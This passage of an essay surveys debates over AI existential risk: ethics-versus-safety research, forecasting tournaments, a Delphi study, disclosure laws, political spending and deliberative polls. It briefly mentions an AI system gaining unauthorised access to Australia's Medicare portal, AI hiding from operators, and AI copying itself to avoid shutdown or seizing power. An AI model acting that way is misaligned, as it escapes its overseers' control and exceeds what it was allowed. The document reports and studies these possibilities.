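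Others reply that the two kinds of harm are connected. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political effects of existing AI could make other existential risks worse. For instance, a country whose citizens no longer trust any source of news might respond badly to an engineered pandemic. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argue that work on current problems could help prevent extinction. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's remark that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström thinks that most of the conflict comes from misunderstandings, and that both sides would do better to unite against people who want to speed AI up.

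Such an alliance could work for measures that serve both purposes, but it would be harder to sustain on open models, where one side may propose what the other wants to prevent.

### Do extinction stories crowd out other worries?

In 2024, Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists in Zurich, ran the first large-scale test of the distraction argument. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports their three online experiments, which had 10,800 participants in total. The first recruited 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New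 York Times* so that the quality of the writing wouldn't differ between groups.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how large their impact would be. If the distraction argument held for individuals, extinction headlines should have lowered the ratings for immediate harms.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
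|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | not measured this way | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | not measured this way | +0.12, uncertain |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | not measured | +0.36, uncertain | +0.07, uncertain |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | not measured | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, uncertain |

The numbers are changes in points on each scale, and "uncertain" means that the change could easily be due to chance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. Extinction headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction, and if anything they also made AI look more capable of immediate harm. The only result that supports the distraction argument is the 0.42-point drop in Study 2, which just missed the usual threshold for significance and did not recur in Study 3. Half the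 participants in Study 2 were British and none in Study 3 were, so a small effect in Britain remains possible.

In every group of Study 3, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms were more likely. Five headlines did not come close to reversing that ranking.

The experiments measured what people said just after reading a few headlines, whereas most critics are worried about laws, grants and careers. Survey participants can rate every danger highly, but a minister with time for only one bill has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also argues that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves questions about institutions open. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes claims only that talk of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present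 ones.

The evidence on institutions is mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 after months of headlines about extinction, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. The next month, ten American philanthropies promised over $200 million for work on AI's current harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the League $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. But at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risks dealt with subjects close to existential risk, and only one with democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said other international bodies were already handling those questions.

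None of this shows what would have happened if nobody had mentioned extinction, and neither does Silva and Oduro's finding that safety papers overtook ethics papers at the main AI conferences. Those conferences accepted 6,946 papers in 2020 and 20,160 in 2025, so a field could lose almost two-thirds of its share and still publish as many papers as before. The claim that talk of extinction makes ordinary people forget present harms looks wrong, but it is still unknown whether such talk has diverted money or laws from those harms.

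### Two research communities that rarely meet

The quarrel can also narrow the debate by keeping researchers apart. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 1,775 papers on AI ethics from the field's two main conferences and 1,780 papers on AI safety from journals, conferences and research groups. They used a language model to judge how far each paper discussed the other field and combined that field's ideas with those of its own. They found that 75% of the ethics papers never referred to safety research and 60% of the safety papers never referred to ethics. Overall, they classed 95.4% of the papers as "disengaged".

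Ethics papers were more hostile when they did mention the other side. Of those that mentioned safety research, 5.5% rejected its whole approach, compared with 0.9% of safety papers that mentioned ethics research. Safety papers were more likely to acknowledge ethical concerns politely without changing their approach.

The 95.4% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the method behind it can't tell whether a paper's silence is deliberate. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tension between the fields, but they count a paper as disengaged if it says little about the other field. An engineer who writes about how a robot copes with noisy sensors has no particular reason to discuss hiring discrimination. The papers were also hard to sort. When the two researchers checked a sample, they agreed only moderately at first, and more after they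 had read the model's explanations and changed some of their judgments.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* looks at who writes papers together instead of who cites whom. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. They also warn that contact between the two camps depends on a few people, because the best-connected 5% of researchers lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between them. That warning is weak, since the figure was 86.4% even when they shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random. Better evidence of separation is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5% under shuffled labels. However, 51% of the researchers with at least two papers had used terms from both fields, which suggests that the separation is only partial.

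Still, the separation between ethics and safety research makes it harder to widen the debate. According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, ethics researchers have developed ways of involving the people whom a technology affects, but safety researchers hardly use them. The field that thinks most about extinction therefore has little practice in consulting the public. The two fields share some subjects, above all the question of whose values an AI system should follow, and that would be an obvious place to start.

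### What the public cannot see

Only AI companies have some of the information needed to estimate the likelihood of a disaster, such as the results of internal tests, how often a model has broken its rules, and what the most capable unreleased models can do. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it did not disclose the model's size, its training data or the computing power used. Kapoor and Narayanan complained that fear of propaganda gave the company a perfect excuse for withholding these details.

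The law now requires more openness, but much of the information goes only to officials. California's SB 53 makes the largest developers publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, though they may redact trade secrets and details that could endanger public safety. They must also summarize for the state the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally, but the public has no right to read these summaries.

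Incident reports follow a similar route. A developer has 15 days to tell the state's emergency office about a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The office will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027. Most categories of incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe, so an AI agent that broke into a website without hurting anyone might not count. New York's law, signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour deadline but doesn't apply until 2027.

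A case from Australia shows how long the public can go without learning of an AI incident. In June 2026, OpenAI gained access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The company learned of this in August, one to three months later, and told the Australian government in September, up to two months after that. A strict reporting deadline could have shortened only the second delay, because such deadlines are counted from when the company discovers the incident. Shortening the first would take better monitoring. Anyone who discussed the risks of AI agents that July lacked a relevant fact that even OpenAI's managers didn't know.

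Employees could fill some of these gaps, but they have had good reasons to keep quiet. In May 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former employees from the promise. The next month, 13 current and former employees wrote in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts. Those laws may not protect someone who warns about a dangerous AI system, because building one may be legal.

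SB 53 helps with this by protecting certain employees who warn the authorities or their managers about a catastrophic danger, even if nobody has broken the law. But it covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage such dangers, and it doesn't protect someone who goes straight to a newspaper. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill with wider protection.

Secrecy affects estimates of likelihood more than questions of value, and some of it is sensible because the information could be dangerous if made public. AI companies publish long reports on their models, and some include embarrassing results, but the company decides which results to publish. An outsider who reads about ten failures can't tell whether there were ten or a thousand, and the difference could matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to accept the risk.

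### Money and politicians

Money can narrow a debate by changing who wins elections, but it can also do so without changing any result, because a politician who sees a group spend millions against a colleague may decide to avoid the subject. The advertisements often avoid it too. In 2024 Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main political fund, spent about $40 million to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of the industry, who lost his seat. The fund's advertisements hardly mentioned cryptocurrency, so most voters would not have guessed who was paying for them.

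Leading the Future, the fund that chose Alex Bores as its first target, has followed Fairshake's example. It started in August 2025 with over $100 million in promises from backers such as the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. By February 2026, Meta had put $65 million into its own funds for state elections. Public First, a group that supports AI safety rules, aimed to raise $50 million for the midterms, and Anthropic gave it $20 million. Even if Public First reached its goal, Leading the Future and Meta's funds together would still have had almost four times as much.

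The largest known donor on the side of regulation is an AI company too. Voters in some districts could hear from two sets of campaigners, both funded by the AI industry, and from nobody who thinks data centres or pandemics matter more.

Industry also spends on lobbying between elections. OpenAI spent $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. Meta spent about $24 million in 2024, but on everything from privacy to taxes. Safety groups are smaller and use other methods besides lobbying. Coefficient Giving, for example, paid for fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics saw this as a billionaire buying influence, while supporters replied that Congress badly needed people who understood the technology. Both views are reasonable. Because so much AI safety funding comes from a single source, these groups depend on even fewer people for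 money than the industry does.

The power of money has limits. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws, although several large technology companies had wanted the ban. SB 53 became law a few months later. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments in 2018 and concluded that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, almost no effect on which candidate people choose in American general elections. Advertising seems to work better in primaries, where voters can't rely on party labels.

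An industry can shape a law even when it loses the final vote. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed. SB 53, the weaker bill that replaced it, left out its rules on liability and on shutting models down. People who saw only the final vote would think the companies had lost.

Governments also narrow the debate when they announce in advance that their country must win the AI race whatever the risk, which leaves little reason to ask citizens how much risk they would accept. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and by the autumn of 2026 he had called warnings of extinction a hoax.

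Britain's position has also changed. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from immediate problems. A year later the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Researchers on both sides of the quarrel over present harms could object to that. In July 2025 China proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, which gives other countries a proposal to discuss, but Chinese citizens have little freedom to campaign for a different policy.

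Official positions can change quickly. Trump cancelled Biden's executive order on his first day back in office, and a later president could do the same to Trump's orders. That is some comfort to people who want a longer public discussion, because a later government might be more willing to listen to its conclusions.

### How fast the subject changes

A careful discussion takes time, and the facts may change before it ends. A citizens' assembly, in which people chosen by lot meet over weeks or months to agree on recommendations, might take 12 months from the first briefing to the final report. Suppose the tasks that an AI system can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, double in length every four months. They would be 8 times as long after 12 months and about 23 times as long after 18.

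If the best AI system could do a one-hour task when the members received their briefing, the best system could do a full day's work by the end of the shorter assembly and almost three days' work by the end of the longer one. A briefing that described AI as an assistant for short tasks would by then be badly out of date.

The doubling time for the length of tasks AI systems can complete is uncertain, and small differences in it compound. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated in March 2025 that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

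| Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | about 17-fold | about 71-fold |
| 4 months | 8-fold | about 23-fold |
| 7 months | about 3-fold | about 6-fold |

These estimates come mostly from software tasks, and METR counts a system as able to do a task if it succeeds half the time. Few of the test tasks are very long, so the measurements are least reliable for the best systems. The trend could also slow down if computing power or money ran short. Danger doesn't rise in proportion to how long a system can work. A system that can work eight times as long might be no more dangerous, or it might have gained one ability, such as hiding from its operators, that matters more than all the rest.

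Like assemblies, parliaments move slowly compared with AI, but that isn't usually seen as a reason for them to stop making laws about it. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. If the length of task AI can complete doubles every seven months, it grew about 50-fold in that time. ChatGPT appeared halfway through the process, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the original proposal had barely considered.

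The speed of change affects technical questions most. Advice on which tests a model should pass, or how many people could misuse it, may be useless within a year. Questions of value probably age more slowly. Parfit's comparison of two nuclear wars dates from 1984 and is no harder to understand today. In the same year, a British committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that scientists not grow human embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days. Parliament made this law in 1990, although nobody could then keep an embryo alive for that long. The rule caused few practical problems until 2016, when two teams grew embryos for 12 or 13 days and some scientists began to ask for a later limit.

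Technology might catch up with a rule about AI within a year or two, whereas it took a quarter of a century to catch up with the embryo rule. Judgments about acceptable risk also depend partly on the benefits, so people who refused a 1% chance of catastrophe in exchange for better office software might reconsider if AI could cure most cancers. They would need to hear about the cure, but they wouldn't have to restart the whole discussion.

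## Can experts who disagree settle priorities by structured argument?

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, an American nonprofit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people spent four months trying to change each other's minds about the greatest threats to humanity. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology. The others were superforecasters, people who had made unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. The institute recruited both groups because each had a reasonable claim to be believed, the specialists because they know their subject and the superforecasters because they have learned from practice how often dramatic predictions fail.

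Unlike most citizens, the participants had months to think, opponents who replied to their arguments and a financial reason to listen. These conditions gave structured argument a good chance of settling existential-risk priorities, if it can settle them at all.

### Paying people to persuade each other

Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams made up only of specialists or only of superforecasters, joined mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments before finalizing their forecasts. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes rewards for accurate predictions and for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

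Accurate forecasts of whether humanity will be extinct by 2100 are difficult to reward, because the answer won't be known for decades and nobody could be rewarded if it were yes. So the organisers also asked participants to predict each other's answers, and rewarded them for coming close. To do well, a sceptic had to understand what the worried participants believed. But this method rewards participants for predicting others' opinions, even if those opinions are all wrong.

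The organisers counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left. They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, which today would mean over 800 million people. The table gives the median estimates for the period up to 2100.

| Threat | Catastrophe: experts | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Extinction: experts | Extinction: superforecasters |
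|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12% | 2.1% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war | 8% | 4% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3% | 0.8% | 1% | 0.01% |
| All causes | 20% | 9% | 6% | 1% |

The experts' estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters' estimate, and their estimate for engineered pandemics was a hundred times as high. Both groups still considered AI the most likely of the three to cause extinction. But the gap between their estimates matters for deciding how much to spend, because a programme that halved the risk from AI would remove about eight times as much risk on the experts' figures as on the superforecasters'. For catastrophes short of extinction, the groups also ranked the risks differently, with the superforecasters putting nuclear war ahead of AI.

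According to *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post about the results, the organisers had hoped that the two groups would converge on good predictions, but the groups didn't. Few people changed their predictions much, even among the most active participants.

This may be because participants brought a general view of how fragile the world is, which an argument about one threat would not have changed. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and engineered pandemics, although the evidence on an AI takeover has little to do with the evidence on nuclear war. The experts were also more likely to have attended an effective altruism meeting (about 42%, compared with 9% of the superforecasters), so they may have been more worried than other specialists in their fields.

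### Which side forecast better?

When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Neither side had clearly forecast better on those questions, so the results gave no clear reason to trust one side more about extinction.

On AI, the experts made better forecasts than the superforecasters, though neither group did well. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this outcome an 8.6% chance, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across that question and three others about AI test scores, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

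The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The experts also predicted that machines would remove 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters predicted 320,000. The machines removed 10,000.

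In both AI and climate, the specialists expected faster change than the superforecasters did, and they were closer to the truth only where change turned out to be fast. That was the case in AI, but the climate experts overestimated change in their own field. The AI experts' better results could therefore reflect either real insight that outsiders lacked or a habit of expecting rapid change, and four AI questions are too few to tell which.

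Overall, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. This is not as bad as it sounds, because many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules are hard to beat on such questions.

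The correlations between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term extinction risk were also all close to zero. That doesn't prove accuracy is irrelevant, because their scores varied too little to reveal much of a relationship. And the questions tested only part of the argument, so someone could be right that an AI system will soon win at mathematics and wrong about whether it would ever kill anyone.

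More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he has, that would count more against the superforecasters' forecast than the experts', but it wouldn't settle what happens once such AI exists.

### Looking for the question that would change minds

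The tournament's discussions may have been too shallow because they covered too many questions and spent too little time on each. The Forecasting Research Institute has also used adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why they disagree. In 2023 it brought together eleven experts who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, most of them superforecasters, to discuss only AI. They estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover.

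The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The gap shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but the worried group's estimate was still about 170 times the sceptics'. Each side had only eleven people, so one or two of them changing their minds can shift the median noticeably. The organisers concluded that neither side had moved much towards the other.

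Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change what they believed. A useful crux had to have an answer by 2030, in time for people to act on it. One of the best they found was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close the gap of roughly twenty percentage points by about one point, or 5%.

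Part of the reason is arithmetical. Suppose a worried expert puts the risk at 20% and a sceptic puts it at 0.1%, and both think there is a one-in-four chance that the evaluator will say yes. The expert would move to 26% after a yes and 18% after a no, while the sceptic would move to 0.25% or 0.05%. The gap between them, which starts at 19.9 percentage points, would widen to 25.75 after a yes and narrow to 17.95 after a no. Weighted by the chance of each answer, the average gap is still 19.9 points.

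This happens with any numbers, as long as the two people agree on how likely each answer is and the sceptic's estimate stays below the expert's. Reasonable people can't expect to revise their estimates in a particular direction, because if they did, they would already have made the change. So a question can be expected to bring two people closer only if they also disagree about how likely each answer is, because then at least one of them is likely to be surprised. Even the best crux had only a small effect, which suggests that the two groups' expectations for the years up to 2030 were too similar for events in those years to settle much of their disagreement.

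The two sides differed more about the distant future and about who bears the burden of proof. Many of the sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly, that people would respond to danger as it appeared, and that a prediction as extreme as human extinction needs strong evidence. The worried experts thought that building something more intelligent than people is dangerous by default, so whoever says it's safe has to prove it. After weeks of discussion, each side could describe the other's position, so misunderstanding can't explain much of the remaining disagreement.

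The two groups agreed surprisingly closely when the organisers asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes less final than extinction, such as a large fall in population or widespread misery. The sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. The sceptics evidently did not think AI was harmless, and some of the dispute was about timing. Timing matters a great deal to a government setting this year's budget, because it has time to learn more before spending heavily if the danger is centuries away, but not if it might arrive within a decade.

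The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which published its first results in November 2025, repeatedly asks several hundred specialists the same kinds of questions. Its experts and superforecasters gave similar answers to most questions about AI progress, and where they differed, the experts usually expected more progress. But the experts disagreed a lot with each other. On average they expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that events had come closest to the fastest of three scenarios, and 28% to choose the slowest. Whether someone is an expert or a superforecaster is therefore a poor predictor of their views on the next few years, though it was a good predictor of their views on extinction.

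### A Delphi study of 24 dangers from AI

A Delphi study surveys experts anonymously over several rounds. After each round, the experts see each other's answers and reasons and may revise their own. Because nobody knows who wrote what, a famous professor's opinion carries no more weight than anyone else's, and people can change their minds without embarrassment.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used this method with 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. For each of 24 kinds of AI risk, from false information to AI systems with dangerous capabilities, the experts divided their probabilities among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the following five years. They did this first for a business-as-usual scenario, in which governments and companies add no safeguards against AI.

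The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. They put dangerous capabilities at 21.5% and competition between developers or states at 16.6%. In a scenario with practical safeguards, all 24 risks stayed above 5%, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

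These numbers are alarming, but "catastrophic" has a much lower threshold here than in the persuasion tournament. An event would qualify if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as democracy. The tournament's threshold was more than 800 million deaths. Hurricane Katrina, which killed fewer than 2,000 people in 2005, would meet the financial criterion because it did over $100 billion of damage.

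The two thresholds are also far apart. At $7 million a life, the value Shulman and Thornley use, $100 billion is worth about 14,000 lives, so the threshold for deaths is about 70 times as high as the one for money. An expert thinking about unemployment could easily imagine $100 billion in losses without imagining any deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent and that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind.

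The study therefore can't rank extinction risks. A danger that will probably cost $200 billion but could never kill everyone might score higher than one with a small chance of ending humanity. Both could fall in the top category, which has no upper limit.

There are also reasons to be careful with the percentages. If all 24 risks were independent and each had only a 5% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one within five years would be 71%, even with safeguards. The combined chance the estimates imply is lower, because the categories overlap. An AI system that helped someone make a bioweapon, for example, could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. People who have to divide 100% among several boxes also tend to put too much in the unlikely ones, which may have inflated the smaller figures. Saeri and colleagues describe the results as a summary of what experts believe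 rather than a measure of how often catastrophes happen, and warn that small changes to the scale could move some risks across the 10% line.

### Who was on the panel, and did they agree?

The 272 experts chose to take part in a three-round study of AI's dangers and were not randomly sampled from everyone who knows about AI. People who think those dangers are exaggerated might have been less willing to join. Many of the experts are also named as authors of the paper, which gave them a stake in the study's success, although the five core researchers handled the design and analysis. The contributors have a wider range of backgrounds than participants in a typical AI safety workshop. They include Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI in Beijing, and the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky, best known for his work on misinformation.

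The margins of error suggest that the panel did not reach a consensus on the likelihood of catastrophe. For dangerous capabilities, the 95% confidence interval around the average of 21.5% runs from 16.9% to 26.4%, which is surprisingly wide for a panel of 272. If all of them had rated this risk, nearly all would have had to be certain either that a catastrophe would happen or that it would not. Probably only some of the panel rated each risk, but even if just 50 rated this one, a typical answer would have been about 17 percentage points from the average.

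People may still have moved closer together over the three rounds, but convergence in a Delphi study is not always a good sign. Some participants revise their answers because they have read a better argument, and others because they see that they are far from the average and assume they missed something. The written reasons help to distinguish these cases, since someone who has learned something can usually say what it was.

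The panel's overall judgments about responsibility are easier to use than its percentages, because a minister could act on the judgments without knowing whether the chance of a catastrophe is 5% or 20%. The experts thought users of AI systems and the general public were the most vulnerable, and that companies developing general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies were the most responsible for dealing with the risks.

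One of the 24 risks was that AI systems might suffer. The scale had no column for harm to an AI, so the researchers asked experts to adapt the human rights column. Several experts said their ratings reflected confusion about the scale more than how much they thought the risk mattered. More rounds would not have fixed this, because the experts first needed to decide whose suffering counts.

### A week of voting on the future

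The Effective Altruism Forum, where commenters argued over the statement on pluralism, held a debate about such questions from 17 to 23 March 2025, called Existential Choices Debate Week. In *Announcing*, Tremlett (2025) asked users to vote on the statement that, "on the margin", it is better to work on preventing our extinction than on improving the futures in which we survive. Voters therefore had to consider where one more person or donor would do the most good. They placed themselves on a line from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and could move at any time during the week.

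About 85 people commented with their votes visible. Roughly two-thirds of them leaned against the statement, meaning they preferred to put extra effort into improving the future rather than ensuring there is one. Only 11 had moved since their first vote, six towards the middle and five away from it, and none appears to have changed sides. People who voted without commenting may have behaved differently, but the commenters were probably the most engaged with the arguments.

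Some of the voters who changed their position gave their reasons in the *Discussion Thread*. One had seen no point in preserving humanity if most lives would be full of suffering. After reading the other side, this voter became much less sure, because only humans seem able to think about moral problems and fix them, and went from 43% disagreement to 7%. Another had argued that humanity would probably avoid extinction from AI but might gradually lose control of its future. When a critic asked whether a total loss of control would lead to extinction anyway, the voter conceded part of the point and went from 71% disagreement to 50%. A third had misread the statement and went from 36% disagreement to 7% after realising this.

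Much of the apparent disagreement was about words, so two people with the same fears about AI could vote at opposite ends of the line. Tremlett defined "our" extinction as the end of all intelligent life that began on Earth, including machines. Under that definition, it would not count as extinction if AI systems killed every human and went on to live happy lives. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that his vote depended on how the definition treated an AI takeover, which he thought would kill nearly everyone only about a third of the time. One voter in the thread ignored the definition because it was so far from the ordinary meaning.

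Other differences were real. A voter who believed that only reducing suffering matters wrote in the *Discussion Thread* that there is "nothing bad about extinction itself". Others cared about the long-term future but doubted that anyone today could predictably improve it, whereas preventing a single disaster seemed possible. Another commenter thought there was a more than 50% chance of extinction within five years, and suspected that many opponents would switch sides if they agreed. He wanted everyone to state their estimate next to their vote, an easy change that would have helped readers tell disagreements about the facts from disagreements about what matters.

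In *jackva's quick takes*, jackva objected to the exercise because few real projects fall clearly on one side of the line, so settling the question would change little. He also thought that publicly weighing extinction against other losses makes a movement look out of touch with most people who try to do good. The first objection is convincing. Research that stops AI systems from seizing power reduces the chance of extinction and also improves the futures in which people survive, and someone who funds it doesn't need to decide which benefit is larger.

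A formal public debate on AI changed minds even less. In Toronto in June 2023, Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark debated the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, arguing that AI research poses an existential threat. A commenter on *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* notes that 92% of the audience said beforehand that they could change their minds, but the vote hardly changed, and a large majority supported the claim at the end. The voting system failed and people had to vote by email afterwards, so even the small change may not be real.

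### Why some disagreements survive

Argument works best on mistakes that a person can recognise. Someone who misread the question or overlooked a consideration can be corrected quickly, as a few voters on the forum were. Near-term forecasts also improve, but mostly through combining them rather than persuading anyone. When the Forecasting Research Institute took the median of many tournament forecasts, it was much more accurate than the typical individual's forecast, because people's errors partly cancelled out.

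Long-term estimates are harder to change because nobody gets feedback on them. A weather forecaster learns every morning whether yesterday's forecast was right, but nobody has seen even one world with superintelligent AI. People therefore rely on a general sense of how the world works, built up over a career, and a few weeks of reading an opponent's essays add little evidence by comparison. Pride and loyalty to friends probably play some part too, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the tournament rewarded people for understanding the other side and most of them still kept their original views.

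Averaging can't settle such a dispute either, because the ranking depends on which average is used. For the tournament's extinction estimates, the ordinary average of the two groups' figures is 0.51% for engineered pandemics and 0.31% for nuclear war, which puts pandemics second after AI. Many forecasters prefer the geometric average, which multiplies the two figures and takes the square root, because it stops the larger figure from dominating. That method gives 0.20% for nuclear war and only 0.10% for pandemics, which puts nuclear war second. The choice of formula therefore decides which threat gets the money, and neither group of forecasters argued about that choice.

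AI ranks first under both methods. Decision-makers can look for conclusions like this one, which hold whichever group is right, and for measures cheap enough to be worthwhile even on the sceptics' estimates. Where no such measure exists, they have to choose which group to believe, and they should at least acknowledge that choice.

Even perfect forecasting may not resolve disagreements about values. If the worried experts and the sceptics agreed that the chance of extinction from AI was 1%, they could still disagree about which benefits would justify that risk, or whether a world of suffering machines would be worse than an empty one. Experts have no special authority on those questions, but they can help whoever decides them by showing how far apart the estimates are and which assumptions produce them.

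## What happens when ordinary people deliberate on dangerous technology?

In 2017 South Korea stopped work on two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, and asked 471 citizens whether to finish them. The president had campaigned against the reactors, but more than a quarter of the work was already done. The organisers used a deliberative poll, a method meant to show what a population would think if everyone had time to study a question and discuss it.

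### How a deliberative poll works

The American political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s, and *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes the usual steps. Organisers first invite a random sample of the population, which stops campaigners from dominating the group. But some people always decline, and those who accept may be unusually interested in politics. All participants then complete a survey before receiving any information.

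Participants then read briefing material vetted for accuracy and balance, discuss it in small groups, and put questions to experts who disagree with one another. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* describes one series of polls in which group discussions alternated with expert sessions, and the groups supplied the questions. At the end, participants answer the survey again individually and don't have to reach a consensus.

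Many polls also have a control group of similar people who answer both surveys without deliberating. If a reactor catches fire between the two surveys, both groups will hear about it. The organisers can subtract the control group's change from the participants' change to better estimate the effect of deliberating.

The South Korean organisers surveyed their panel before it received any information, after presentations and study materials, and after a three-day session. Among panel members who chose a side, 57% wanted to resume construction at the start and 59% at the end, according to *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), which compares the panel with AI imitations of it. The undecided share changed more, falling from over a third of the panel to about 3%. The government accepted the result and resumed construction.

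Other polls have changed opinion more. According to *DeliberationBench*, large net changes are not uncommon, participants learn measurably, and opponents can move closer together on complex policies, though not on issues that are mainly about identity. The effects can also last. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues compared more than 500 American voters who had deliberated for a weekend with a control group, and the two groups still voted differently about a year later. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) links changes of opinion to well-reasoned arguments, which is some evidence that people don't change their minds just to fit in. Much of the evidence comes from Fishkin and his colleagues, who also run many of the polls, so studies by outsiders would be welcome.

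A citizens' assembly usually has fewer members than a deliberative poll, and they meet for much longer and have to agree on their advice, as members of France's climate convention did. They can write proposals that the organisers never thought of, whereas poll participants can only answer the survey's questions. But the need to agree may hide a minority's doubts, and without identical surveys before and after the meetings, it is hard to tell how much members changed their minds.

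### A citizens' court in Cambridge, Massachusetts

In 1976, before deliberative polls existed, Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join genes from different organisms. Some biologists feared that a dangerous new microbe might escape. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, who had a long feud with Harvard, called public hearings. In a transcript in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), he tells the university's delegation to avoid abbreviations because most people in the room are laypeople.

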